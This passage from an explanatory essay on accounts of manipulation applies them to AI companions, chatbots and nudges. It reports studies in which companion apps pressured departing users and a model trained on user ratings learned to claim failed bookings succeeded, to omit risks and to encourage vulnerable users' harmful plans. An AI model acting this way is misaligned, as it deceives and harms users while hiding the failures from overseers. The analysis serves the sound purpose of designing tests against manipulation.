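| Ignores the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral farewell | None | 16 seconds | 0.2 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell, but they seem to have delayed most departures without changing the person's mind. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In about three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, including 54% of those whom the companion had begged not to go. Like the user who valued leaving at 12, they left anyway but had to get through an awkward exchange first.

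Politeness may also explain part of the measured effect. The neutral farewell wished people a peaceful day and needed no answer, while a reply such as "You're leaving already?" invites one. A control message with a friendly question would have shown how much of the difference came from politeness.

Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, often to object, and curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. The researchers had doubted that one short conversation would create enough closeness for guilt to matter. The experiment therefore can't show what guilt does to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

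The most effective tactic is also the hardest to classify as pressure. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" makes staying seem more valuable without obviously making leaving worse. The message is closer to an offer if the companion has something worth hearing, and a trick if the companion has nothing to add.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the companion begged the user to stay and 74 after it described grabbing the user's arm. The average after the hint was 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell. A company that responded only to complaints would probably remove the open pressure and keep the hint, which holds people longest.

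### Which pressures a tester can see

The two researchers who classified the replies almost always agreed, with a reliability of at least 0.91 out of 1 for every app. A transcript is unusually good evidence when a user says goodbye, because the user has just said what they want. A tester can also see when a system repeats a request after a refusal, and can count the steps a company requires to cancel. But in three collections of chatbot conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations. When users haven't said what they want, the tester has to infer it.

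High agreement doesn't show that the categories are right. The largest category, with about 128 cases, was replies suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, but polite hosts also say "Leaving already?" to their guests. Someone who thought that tactic harmless would still count at least 246 of the 1,000 replies as manipulative.

A rule against pressuring users who say goodbye would also need an exception for emergencies. If a user who has been talking about suicide writes "goodbye", the right reply may be "Please don't go yet. Are you safe?" This reply presses the user to answer and makes it harder to leave, so a tester who saw only the last two messages would probably count it as a violation.

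Whether other kinds of pressure are legitimate depends on the relationship. "I'm disappointed in you" may be acceptable from a coaching app if the user asked it to be strict. The same words from an assistant that controls access to medical appointments could make a patient afraid of getting worse care, much as the doctor's displeasure could. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to know what the user asked for and what the system controls. Detecting nagging requires a longer record of messages, because the thirtieth reminder about an unfinished lesson may be worded the same as the first.

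A rule against pressure would cover the nagging teenager and the subscription. It would need a suitable test of legitimacy to treat the smoking warning correctly, because the picture does make smoking more unpleasant. It would allow the subliminal message. The scammer's victim feels enormous pressure to send money, but would feel just as much if the child really were in trouble, so the problem is that the text is false.

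Subtler methods don't penalize refusal. A surgeon who says "90% survival" doesn't make it harder for the patient to decline the operation, and neither does an assistant that describes two successful trials and leaves out eight failures. Philosophers who say only that pressure is sufficient for manipulation can accept that their account doesn't cover these cases, but a designer would need a separate rule for deception and framing.

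## Attempts to unite trickery and pressure

A designer who forbids both trickery and illegitimate pressure will cover most of the clear cases of manipulation. But using one word for both is odd, since a scammer's lie and a teenager's nagging seem to work quite differently. Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that the trickery and pressure accounts each capture only some of the clear cases, and that the two kinds of manipulation have something in common. Other philosophers join the accounts together, and some think the two kinds have no common feature.

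If trickery and pressure share a feature, a designer can test for that feature and may catch tactics that nobody has listed yet. Otherwise the designer needs a list of tactics and has to extend it whenever someone invents a new one.

### Either trickery or pressure

Rudinow's 1978 paper was one of the first philosophical analyses of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with the idea that people attempt to manipulate someone when they try to influence that person's behaviour by deception, pressure, or playing on a supposed weakness.

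One of his cases shows why deception isn't enough to explain manipulation. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal, but the psychiatrist sees through him. He then threatens to kill himself in circumstances where no responsible doctor could turn him away. The psychiatrist still isn't fooled, but has to admit him.

Rudinow then narrowed his definition, counting pressure as manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. The psychiatrist's case fits this definition awkwardly, because the "weakness" is a doctor's sense of duty. If that counts as a weakness, so does almost anything a decent person cares about. Noggle doubted in 1996 that Rudinow's cases were manipulation, since they involve manoeuvring someone into a position with very few options.

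Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, wrote an either-or definition for AI systems that act only by producing text. A system's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of three reasons:

- it bypassed the person's rational deliberation
- the person adopted a faulty mental state
- the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it said

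A response benefits the system if it serves the objective its developers trained it on. Kenton and colleagues included this condition to separate manipulation that the objective rewards from mere error. They don't require the system to intend anything, so a tester can apply the definition without deciding whether a language model has intentions.

The benefit condition excludes less than it seems to. If developers train a chatbot on users' ratings, anything users like benefits it, including a good joke. The condition also leaves out people who resist, such as a user who feels guilty about leaving a companion app but leaves anyway. The pressure clause doesn't cover peer pressure, which Kenton and colleagues list as an example. When a system suggests that the user's friends would disapprove, the cost comes from the friends, not the system.

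They concede that the definition may be too wide, since it can cover frightening pictures about smoking, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that briefly create a false belief. They suggest that some entertainment might not count if the system makes clear that it is entertaining people. From a security point of view, they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it benefits the person. The definition is sensible for deciding which messages to investigate, but a company that used it to decide which to block would have to block a lot of harmless conversation.

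### Both at once

Greenspan suggested in 2003 that cases of manipulation "seem to have a foot in both" coercion and deception. One of her examples is a professor whose students condition him to move while lecturing. The students threaten him, in a sense, because he loses their attention if he stands where he likes. He also doesn't know they are staging their boredom, so he takes it more seriously than he otherwise would.

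The same analysis fits Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to whitewash a fence by pretending to enjoy the job. They will feel envious or frustrated if he doesn't let them join in, and they don't realise that he set out to make them feel this way.

But if all manipulation had to combine trickery and pressure, many clear cases would not count. The Stanford entry points out that peer pressure can work without any false belief, and misdirection without any pressure. Greenspan herself gives similar cases. In one, a colleague habitually asks for your agreement just before you have to teach, in a state of agitation that tends to spread to you. She thinks he is still manipulating you to some extent even after you have caught on and stopped agreeing, because he distracts you while you deliberate. In another, a department makes everyone announce their vote before a secret ballot, and nobody hides the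 pressure to conform.

So the objection defeats a definition that requires both trickery and pressure, but it isn't clear that Greenspan holds one. She says she wants to explain what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. She compares it to price-fixing because the manipulator takes an unfair share of control over the other person's choice.

### Error rates of combined rules

If a message counts as manipulative whenever it fails either the trickery test or the pressure test, the combined rule has all the false positives of both tests. The total is smaller when both tests wrongly flag the same messages.

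Suppose a company checks 100,000 messages, of which 500 are tricks, 500 apply illegitimate pressure and 99,000 are acceptable. It has one test for trickery and one for pressure. Each test catches 90% of the messages it is meant for and wrongly flags 5% of all others, and the errors are independent. The company then considers adding a test for bypassing reason, but this test is useless because it flags 5% of every kind of message.

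| Rule | Manipulative messages caught, out of 1,000 | Acceptable messages flagged, out of 99,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery test only | 475 | 4,950 | 8.8% |
| Trickery or pressure | 905 | about 9,650 | 8.6% |
| Trickery, pressure or bypassing | about 910 | about 14,100 | 6.1% |
| Both trickery and pressure | 45 | about 250 | 15% |

Adding the pressure test nearly doubles the false positives, but it also nearly doubles the number of manipulative messages caught, so the share of flags that are correct hardly changes. The bypassing test adds about 4,500 false positives and catches almost no additional manipulation. Flagging only messages that fail both the trickery and pressure tests removes most of the false positives, but it misses more than 95% of the manipulation because no message in this example combines trickery with pressure.

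Real errors would probably overlap more than this. A graphic smoking warning might fail both the bypassing test and the pressure test, and the combined rule would flag it only once. If the trickery and pressure tests wrongly flagged the same messages, joining them would add no false positives. A designer could measure the overlap on a labelled sample before deciding whether another test is worth adding.

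### Pressure as a mistake

An either-or definition doesn't explain why its parts belong together. Noggle tries to explain this with the mistake account, which counts giving in to pressure as a kind of mistake.

Suppose someone pressures a person by making it worse for them to refuse. If giving in is now the better choice, a person who gives in has chosen correctly, and Noggle doesn't count this as manipulation. If refusing is still better, a person who sees this will give in only if they make an akratic choice, like someone who eats a third slice of cake while thinking that they shouldn't.

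The same reasoning applies to rewards. A reward that makes an option the best one available gives someone a good reason to take it, while a smaller one works only if the person overreacts to it. As Cohen quotes him, Noggle holds that manipulative pressure succeeds only when the target "mistakenly chooses the lesser good". Both kinds of manipulation therefore work by getting people to make mistakes, trickery in their state of mind and pressure in their choices. Noggle defends this view at length in a 2025 book.

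In the goodbye example, leaving was worth 10 to the user and staying was worth 8. A user who rightly judged that the confirmation screens lowered the value of leaving by 3, to 7, made no mistake by staying. Suppose a second user judges that the screens lower it by only 1, to 9, but is moved as if they lowered it by 3. This user also stays, and ends up with 8 instead of 9 by their own judgment. On Noggle's account, only the second user is manipulated.

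Another user might believe the cost is 3 because the app displays a false message that logging off takes twenty minutes. This user follows their own judgement, but that judgement is based on a false belief, so the case counts as trickery on this account.

The first two users see the same screens and do the same thing, so a tester can't distinguish them from a record of their clicks. The tester would have to find out what each user thought of the screens when they gave up. Asking them the next day whether they regretted staying wouldn't establish this, because people sometimes regret choices they fully endorsed at the time.

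The account also implies, awkwardly, that a company could stop manipulating some customers by obstructing them more. Suppose the burden of the screens really is only 1, and some users give up against their own judgement. If the company made the screens tedious enough to raise the burden to 3, giving up would become the sensible choice. Noggle can say that the company would then be wronging its customers in some other way. That may be true, but a designer who adopted his account would still need a separate rule against making it unreasonably hard to leave.

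### When giving in is reasonable

Cohen argues that people often yield to manipulative pressure reasonably. He borrows a case from Barnhill in which your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you are still discussing it, your partner calls to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and you judge that going is now better than disappointing them. You understand what has happened and have made no mistake, but your partner seems to have manipulated you.

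In another of Cohen's cases, a friend keeps wavering between two options, though everyone can see that the first is better for her and that she will end up choosing it. You fear she will miss her chance, so you rush and irritate her until she shouts that she will take the first option. Cohen considers this manipulation, even though she chose what was best by her own standards.

Cohen also thinks that being willing to yield is partly a virtue. People who live together need some readiness to go along with others, some doubt about their own judgement, and a sense of when to trust someone who can't explain their reasons at that moment. They don't usually work out whether resisting is worth the trouble. Someone with these habits will sometimes give in more readily than the pressure warrants, and he denies that this is always a mistake.

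His last objection is that the size of a reaction isn't what makes pressure manipulative. Depending on the relationship, a sexual incentive may seem manipulative where an equally strong financial one does not. Noggle's account depends on whether the person overreacts, so it doesn't explain the difference.

A defender of the mistake account has two possible replies. One is to deny that the camping case is manipulation, because the partner changed your circumstances, perhaps unfairly, but didn't affect your judgement. This reply is consistent, but it also applies to the parent who gives in to nagging and buys a phone to get some peace. Nagging is one of the clearest test cases of manipulation, so the account would wrongly exclude it, at least for parents who think clearly about the purchase.

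The other reply relies on the wording of Noggle's 2020 article, which defines manipulation as the *attempt* to get someone to make a mistake. A teenager who hopes to wear the parent down is attempting this, even if the parent turns out to reason well. But the reply doesn't help with a partner who expects you to weigh the children's disappointment correctly, or with the friend who rushes the waverer towards the right choice. A tester would also need evidence about what the influencer was trying to do as well as what the target thought.

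The dispute continues in the Journal of Practical Ethics, whose *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) lists Noggle's new statement of the mistake account and Cohen's article on the moral status of manipulation. The camping case seems to me the most serious objection, because readers can accept it without sharing Cohen's wider views about social life.

### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". She connected manipulation with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, interference with rational deliberation, and playing on non-rational impulses, but in her view none of these is necessary or sufficient for an influence to be manipulative.

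Cohen develops this idea in his 2025 book. One of his cases is meant to show that someone can be manipulated without making a mistake. A beggar waits until a father takes his children into an expensive chocolate shop before asking him for money. The father isn't in a rush, his hand is already in his pocket, and he wants to set a good example, so he gives. He has acted on his own values and has no false belief, but the beggar has skilfully manoeuvred him. Another case is meant to show that causing a mistake isn't always manipulation. A passer-by asks a bad-tempered man whether the street leads to the market. The man knows it does but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. This leaves the passer-by with a false belief, but Cohen doesn't think it is manipulation, because the man paid no attention to how the passer-by's mind works.

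The beggar case is persuasive, though some people would call his timing good salesmanship. The case of the bad-tempered man depends more on how one uses the word "manipulation", since Noggle counts lying as a form of it. A designer can leave that question open, because a rule against lying would cover this case anyway.

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, argues that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. Cohen calls this "mechanification" but denies that it always involves disrespect. How well the metaphor fits depends on six features, most of which come in degrees. The influencer intends to work on the person in this way, gets into the person's head, exploits psychological vulnerabilities, and isn't transparent. The influence has effects the person doesn't want, and it departs from what one would expect in the situation.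 Clear cases have many of these features, and there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence.

Cohen thinks that people need an intuitive grasp of such situations to apply even a good definition. In one example, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there, though he is really hoping she will bring her friend. In a second version, David knows that Dina is attracted to him, and he approaches her with the same advice. Cohen thinks David manipulates her only in the second version, although his advice and hidden motive are the same in both. Cohen is criticising one of Gorin's definitions, which doesn't specify that it matters who started the conversation.

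### A checklist and its threshold

A designer might turn Cohen's features into a weighted checklist. The scores below are invented. A feature scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is strongly present.

| Feature | Scammer | Nagging teenager | Smoking warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to operate the person like a mechanism | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gets into the person's head | 2 | 1 | 1 |
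| Exploits a vulnerability | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Is not transparent | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Has unwanted effects | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Departs from what one would expect | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose the rule flags anything that scores at least half of the maximum. With equal weights the maximum is 12, and the rule flags the scammer and the teenager but not the warning, which matches the usual verdicts. If the designer doubles the weights for lack of transparency and for departing from what one would expect, the maximum rises to 16 and the threshold to 8. The teenager's nagging still scores 6, so the rule no longer flags it, even though only the weights have changed. Cohen's theory doesn't specify which weights are right.

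The checklist would still be a rule. It would be checkable if different scorers gave similar scores and the designer measured its errors on a labelled sample. The first feature is the weakest part. A scorer may have no way to judge whether a chatbot intends to operate someone like a mechanism except by asking whether the message seems manipulative, which the checklist is supposed to determine. Adding up the scores also ignores how features interact. For example, secrecy matters much more in financial advice than in planning a surprise party.

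The designer chooses the threshold for flagging messages separately. With enough labelled examples, the designer could estimate the probability *p* that people would judge a message with a given score to be manipulative. Let *M* be how bad it is to miss a manipulative message and *F* how bad it is to flag an acceptable one. Flagging is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). The threshold is therefore 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive.

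These errors harm different people. A company that blocks an acceptable message may find that its users spend less time on its product, while a missed manipulative message may seriously harm a user without the company losing anything. A company that sets its own threshold therefore has a reason to set it too high. A regulator could set it instead, or require the company to publish its weights and threshold so that users and outside testers can challenge them.

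## Manipulation without intent: indifference to reasons

Many companies use A/B testing, in which software shows different versions of a page to different customers and compares what they do. Some tools then automatically switch every customer to the winning version. Suppose a manager who wants fewer cancellations lets such a tool choose among 50 machine-written cancellation pages. The winning page warns customers that they are about to "lose everything" and puts the cancel button below three screens of text. Nobody at the company set out to frighten customers or wear them down, and perhaps nobody has read the page.

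If an employee had written the page to produce these effects, most people would call it manipulative. But the accounts of Noggle, Renzo, and Susser and colleagues all require an intention that nobody at this company had. Klenk therefore uses automated A/B testing as a counterexample to the trickery account.

### Reckless and unconscious manipulators

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two philosophers who argue that people can manipulate others without planning to. One of them, Marcia Baron, thinks manipulation needs only "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator wants someone to do something and is reckless about how to get them to do it. Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of this intention.

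In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

One could deny that Joan manipulates anyone, or say that she has an unconscious aim. An unconscious aim is plausible, because she gives the presents to the people she feels neglected by. If she has one, her case shows only that the intention needn't be conscious. An A/B testing tool has no unconscious resentment that could supply such an aim. Baron's idea fits the company better, because the manager wanted fewer cancellations and didn't care how the tool achieved them.

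The Stanford entry considers treating an algorithm as manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. This puts the blame on someone who could have prevented it. However, another company might review its pages carefully, miss the problem, and show its customers the same warning and the same three screens. On this view, nobody would be manipulating those customers. If instead only beings with intentions can manipulate, a rule against manipulation wouldn't apply to either company's page.

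### Klenk's two conditions

The indifference account replaces the aim to mislead with the absence of a better aim. Klenk defines manipulative action by two conditions:

- the influencer aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method
- the influencer disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing, thinking or feeling it

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk restates the second condition so that an influence is manipulative if the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain why the influencer chose their method. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do because they recognise those reasons. Klenk allows that pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons, as arguments can.

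The account explains the scam message from a supposed child in distress differently. Klenk points out that fraudsters rarely care about deceiving people for its own sake. This one wants money and would presumably send a true message if it brought in more.

A video platform's "watch next" feature meets both conditions if it picks whatever will keep people watching. It would select an extremist video in the same way as a lecture the viewer has been hoping to find. A broadband company might train its support chatbot on the replies that led customers to buy upgrades. The chatbot would then recommend a faster plan because similar replies led to sales, whether or not the customer needs one.

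According to Klenk, people with good intentions can still be manipulators. Parents and the designers of well-meant nudges, for example, may care whether people have good reasons to do something but still choose a method of influence only because it works. He doesn't define manipulation as wrong, though, and suspects that it is often permissible with young children.

Of the five test cases with firm verdicts, the account correctly classifies the subliminal message, the scammer, the nagging teenager and the subscription, assuming that each influencer uses whatever works. The verdict on the smoking warning depends on how officials chose the picture. It isn't manipulative if they chose the picture because it helps smokers appreciate a danger they underestimate, but the same picture is manipulative if they tested 40 and printed the one that made the most people quit.

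### Function instead of intention

An A/B testing tool can't disregard anything, so Klenk offers a reading of the account that doesn't mention states of mind. It relies instead on the function of an influence, meaning the effect that explains why the influence is there. A heart's function is to pump blood, although nobody intended it. Likewise, the cancellation page's function is to keep customers, because the tool selected it for that effect. Revealing reasons played no part in the selection, so the page is manipulative.

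A designer can often look up this kind of function, because the tool's settings record what it was maximising. A chatbot's sentences are harder to explain, because they depend on the text the model learned from, the ratings it received in training, and the company's instructions. A pushy sentence may have become common because it sold upgrades, or the model may have copied it from sales scripts. The designer could compare the model's replies before and after the sales training. If the training made the sentence more common, the sentence's effect on sales probably helps explain why the model uses it.

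### Comparing a reply with one that reveals reasons

Klenk suggests, as an initial idea, a way to detect indifference. For a particular user and situation, a tester works out what the system would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons, then compares this with the actual output. The tester treats a discrepancy as evidence of indifference. Unlike a comparison with the choices of better-informed users, this test requires no information about what users go on to do.

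Suppose a customer tells the broadband chatbot that video calls freeze every evening. The company's records show that the line is much faster than a video call requires, but the Wi-Fi signal is weak in the customer's study. The chatbot replies, "Our 500-megabit plan is perfect for busy households. I can upgrade you today for $15 more a month." A reply meant to reveal the customer's reasons would explain that the line is fast enough, that the Wi-Fi is probably the problem, and that moving the router is worth trying before paying for anything. The actual reply omits these facts, which helps the company sell the upgrade.

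The best source for the comparison reply is probably the same model before its sales training, given the same records and an instruction to help the customer understand the problem. Giving the sales-trained model a new instruction would be easier, but the training might still affect its answer. A technician could write the reply, but a difference might reflect the technician's knowledge or style.

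Because models don't always give the same answer, the tester should run each version many times. The tester should also change the facts, so that in some conversations the line really is too slow and the upgrade would help. The table gives invented results for 100 conversations of each kind.

| | Recommends the upgrade when it would help | Recommends the upgrade when it would not help |
|---|---|---|
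| Version instructed to reveal reasons | 88 | 6 |
| Version trained on sales | 95 | 71 |

The sales-trained version recommends the upgrade to most customers who don't need it. But the two versions barely differ when the upgrade would help, because honest advice then also leads to a sale. A tester who tried only those conversations would miss the indifference. Gorin's Candidate Green presents the same difficulty, because she gives voters good arguments but would drop them if something else won more votes. The test therefore has to include cases where the customer's reasons and the company's interests diverge.

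A discrepancy can also have an innocent explanation. The sales-trained version may have recommended the upgrade because it had no access to the line test. Such mistakes should sometimes lead it to recommend too cheap a plan, so errors that nearly always favour the company are better evidence of indifference.

Personal decisions have no equivalent of a line test, so testers will disagree about what a good reply should mention. Klenk accepts that the account needs to explain in more detail what it takes to reveal reasons.

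### What a training objective can show

A tester can also look for evidence in how a company trained its system. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues discuss how to measure the four features that a definition of AI manipulation might include. The table applies these features to the broadband chatbot.

| Feature | Question about the chatbot | Possible evidence | Difficulty |
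|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would changing the customer's beliefs or behaviour increase its reward in training? | The training objective, data and setup | The system may not act on the incentive |
| Intent | Does it behave as if it were planning how to sell? | Whether it finds another approach when one stops working | Researchers don't agree on a test |
| Covertness | Is the customer unaware of how it is influencing them? | Interviews with customers | Asking about an influence can lead people to report one |
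| Harm | Is the customer worse off than they would otherwise have been? | A comparison with customers who didn't use it | People change anyway, and disagree about which changes are harmful |

A designer can find a system's incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, and from those things to its reward. The chatbot's reply affects what the customer believes about the frozen calls, the belief affects whether they upgrade, and an upgrade earns the reward. Since this path runs through the customer's belief, the chatbot has an incentive to change that belief, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. If the company instead rewarded the chatbot whenever a customer didn't call again, an accurate diagnosis would help it earn the reward, but so would discouraging the customer from calling back.

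The training objective alone doesn't show whether a system will manipulate people. A model trained only to imitate text has no sales target, but it can still learn manipulative tactics from the text. A system may also never discover a tactic that its objective would reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat an incentive as neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, and they recommend examining the whole training setup.

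They use intent to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. In their sense, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, even if it has nothing like a human mind. They worry that a definition without intent would count a single harmful reply, tried at random during training, as manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) also judge intent by behaviour in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, where they adopt a definition on which a manipulative system "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" intentionally and covertly.

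Klenk's functional reading treats the random reply differently. A reply the system tries once by chance has no function yet, but it acquires one if training keeps it because it works. His account doesn't require manipulation to be harmful or covert. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, a requirement that would exclude the exhausting subscription.

### Models trained on users' ratings

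Chatbot companies have a reason to train on users' ratings, since users provide them for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on what a model might learn from such ratings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talked to simulated users, and other language models gave the users' thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely. The researchers repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

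The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 starting points. Before training, the model rarely did anything harmful in most of them, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users couldn't see the failure. They tended to give poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with extreme political opinions.

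At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by mixing in users who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while treating the others appropriately. This behaviour would be easy to miss, because at that rate a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users.

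The experiment can't show how often real users would teach a model to manipulate them, because the researchers chose the feedback. They also concede that the setting in which users asked for advice was unrealistic. They had a model write hints of gullibility or dependence into the vulnerable users' descriptions, and real vulnerable users may be harder to recognise. But the study of British adults' political opinions offers some related evidence from real people, since methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

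Reading the model's reasoning didn't settle whether it intended to manipulate. When Williams and colleagues gave it a private space to reason before replying, some of what it wrote was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, it wrote justifications for whatever the training had rewarded. A tester looking for a plan to deceive might take these justifications as evidence that the model was sincere. On Klenk's account, the tester can judge whether the replies are manipulative without settling the model's intent, because the replies became common by earning good ratings. The tester can also compare them with the replies of the model before training, which usually gave appropriate advice in the same conversations.

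### Whether every optimised system manipulates

The indifference account may cover far too much. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, so even a correct and useful answer may be worded as it is because people liked similar answers. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar problem for definitions that count all intentional influence as manipulation. They describe a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve students' results, which has to change what students believe to be of any use. Klenk acknowledges the risk that his account will make all generative AI count as manipulative, in which case it couldn't be used to tell legitimate systems from illegitimate ones.

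He could accept this result because he doesn't define manipulation as wrong, but a designer would then need another test to decide what to forbid.

A better reply distinguishes systems that use anything effective from systems that choose only among methods that reveal reasons. In his manuscript on interpersonal manipulation, Klenk proposes a counterfactual test that supports this distinction. Someone who isn't manipulating would have chosen a different method if the one they used had not revealed reasons. Suppose the broadband company rejects every reply that misstates the cause of the problem or hides that an upgrade won't help. It then trains the chatbot to prefer whichever of the remaining replies sells best. The company still wants sales, but the chatbot would have given a different reply if the one it gave had concealed the customer's reasons.

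The same distinction applies to the maths exercises. A system that orders the exercises so that students understand each step helps them see why the answers are correct. If it also sends whatever reminders bring students back most often, including false warnings that they are falling behind, those reminders are manipulative even though the exercises aren't.

Klenk might not fully accept this answer. He says manipulators never care about revealing reasons as a final end, and the broadband company may screen its replies only to avoid a fine. But he also says a marketer whose poster describes a medicine's real benefits needn't care about the goals of everyone who reads it. If the marketer can be honest for commercial reasons, so can the company. A designer has good reason to accept the weaker requirement that the company screen out misleading replies, whatever its motive, because a tester can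 check whether a screen rejects such replies more easily than what the company ultimately cares about.

The reply depends on the quality of the screen. Williams and colleagues used language models as judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. A company that trains a chatbot against a screen should therefore also test it with a check not used in training, such as changing whether the upgrade would help and seeing whether the advice changes too.

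## Nudges as test cases for the accounts

On Klenk's account, people who mean well still manipulate others if they choose a method of influence only because it works. Governments and employers often choose nudges for that reason alone, and critics have accused them of manipulation ever since Thaler and Sunstein popularised nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*.

Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* opens with Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias in a large city's schools. She finds that she can raise the consumption of an item by as much as 25% by rearranging the food, without changing the menu. Thaler and Sunstein call the context in which people choose the "choice architecture", and someone who designs it, like Carolyn, a choice architect. They define a nudge as a feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without removing any options or altering the financial incentives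 much. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Moving fruit to eye level is a nudge, but banning or taxing junk food is not. *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan, 2023) points out that the boundary is vague, because a ten-pence charge for a plastic bag is trivial for some shoppers and a real cost for others.

Nudges are a hard test for accounts of manipulation. They are mild, and their designers often want to help, so if anything is wrong with them, neither great force nor bad motives can explain it. They also work in very different ways. The political theorist Martin Wilkinson gives two clear cases: a government doesn't manipulate anyone by making credit card companies state their charges clearly, but it does manipulate jobseekers by giving them bogus psychometric tests to boost their resilience. He thinks the same technique can be manipulative in one situation and not in another, so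 nobody can approve or condemn nudges as a group.

### Five nudges and how they work

Calorie labels on a menu give diners information they can use or ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even these labels might steer people by what they mention, since they draw attention to health and away from taste.

With default enrolment, an employer puts new staff into a pension plan unless they opt out. Many people stay in because they never get round to leaving, while others may take the default as a sign that the employer recommends the plan.

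Food at eye level is easier to notice, so customers are more likely to take it. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, thinks they respond to it without deliberating.

A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. These are the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival figure. Thaler and Sunstein report that even doctors respond this way. A common explanation is that each wording draws attention to a different outcome.

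The last nudge is a message about what most people do. Universities in Montana told their students, accurately, that 81% of the state's college students had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. Most students had overestimated how much the others drank, so the message corrected a mistake. It may also have appealed to students' wish to fit in.

The same message can affect two people differently. Wilkinson's water bill in New Zealand showed that his household used more than the average family, so he looked for a leak and fixed it. Someone else might have taken shorter showers to be more like the neighbours.

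### Where the accounts disagree

The table shows what five accounts imply about each nudge. "Bypassing" here means skipping conscious deliberation, and the trickery column follows Noggle. A "yes" means that the nudge is manipulative on that account.

| Nudge | Bypassing | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie label | No | No | No, if calories matter to the choice | No | No, if chosen to inform people |
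| Default enrolment | Yes, for people who never think about it | Possibly, if undisclosed | Only if it implies a false recommendation | No, if opting out is easy | Yes, if chosen only to raise enrolment |
| Food at eye level | Yes | Probably | Disputed | No | Yes, if chosen only to change what people eat |
| "90% survival" | Unclear, since the patient deliberates | Yes, if the patient can't easily notice the effect | Depends on what the surgeon thinks the patient is neglecting | No | Yes, if chosen only to get consent |
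| What most people do | Unclear, since people can think about it | Usually no | No, if true and relevant | Only if it threatens disapproval | Depends on why the sender chose it |

The pressure column contains almost no manipulation because Thaler and Sunstein's definition rules out most pressure. An influence that is hard to refuse isn't a nudge. Messages about other people come closest to pressure. In an Indian village, health workers posted children's medical test results in public so that fathers would compete to improve their children's health. A blog associated with Thaler and Sunstein's book listed this as a nudge, but Saghai disagrees because the posting was designed to control the fathers through social norms and male rivalry.

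Default enrolment shows that the accounts differ on what evidence to look for as well as on what counts as manipulation. Suppose two employees stay in the same pension plan, one after reading the terms and the other without opening the letter. On the bypassing account, the default may have manipulated only the second. On the indifference account, whether it was manipulative depends on the employer's reason for choosing it, not on the employees' thinking. A tester who interviewed the employees would learn little about that reason.

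### Making the salad stand out

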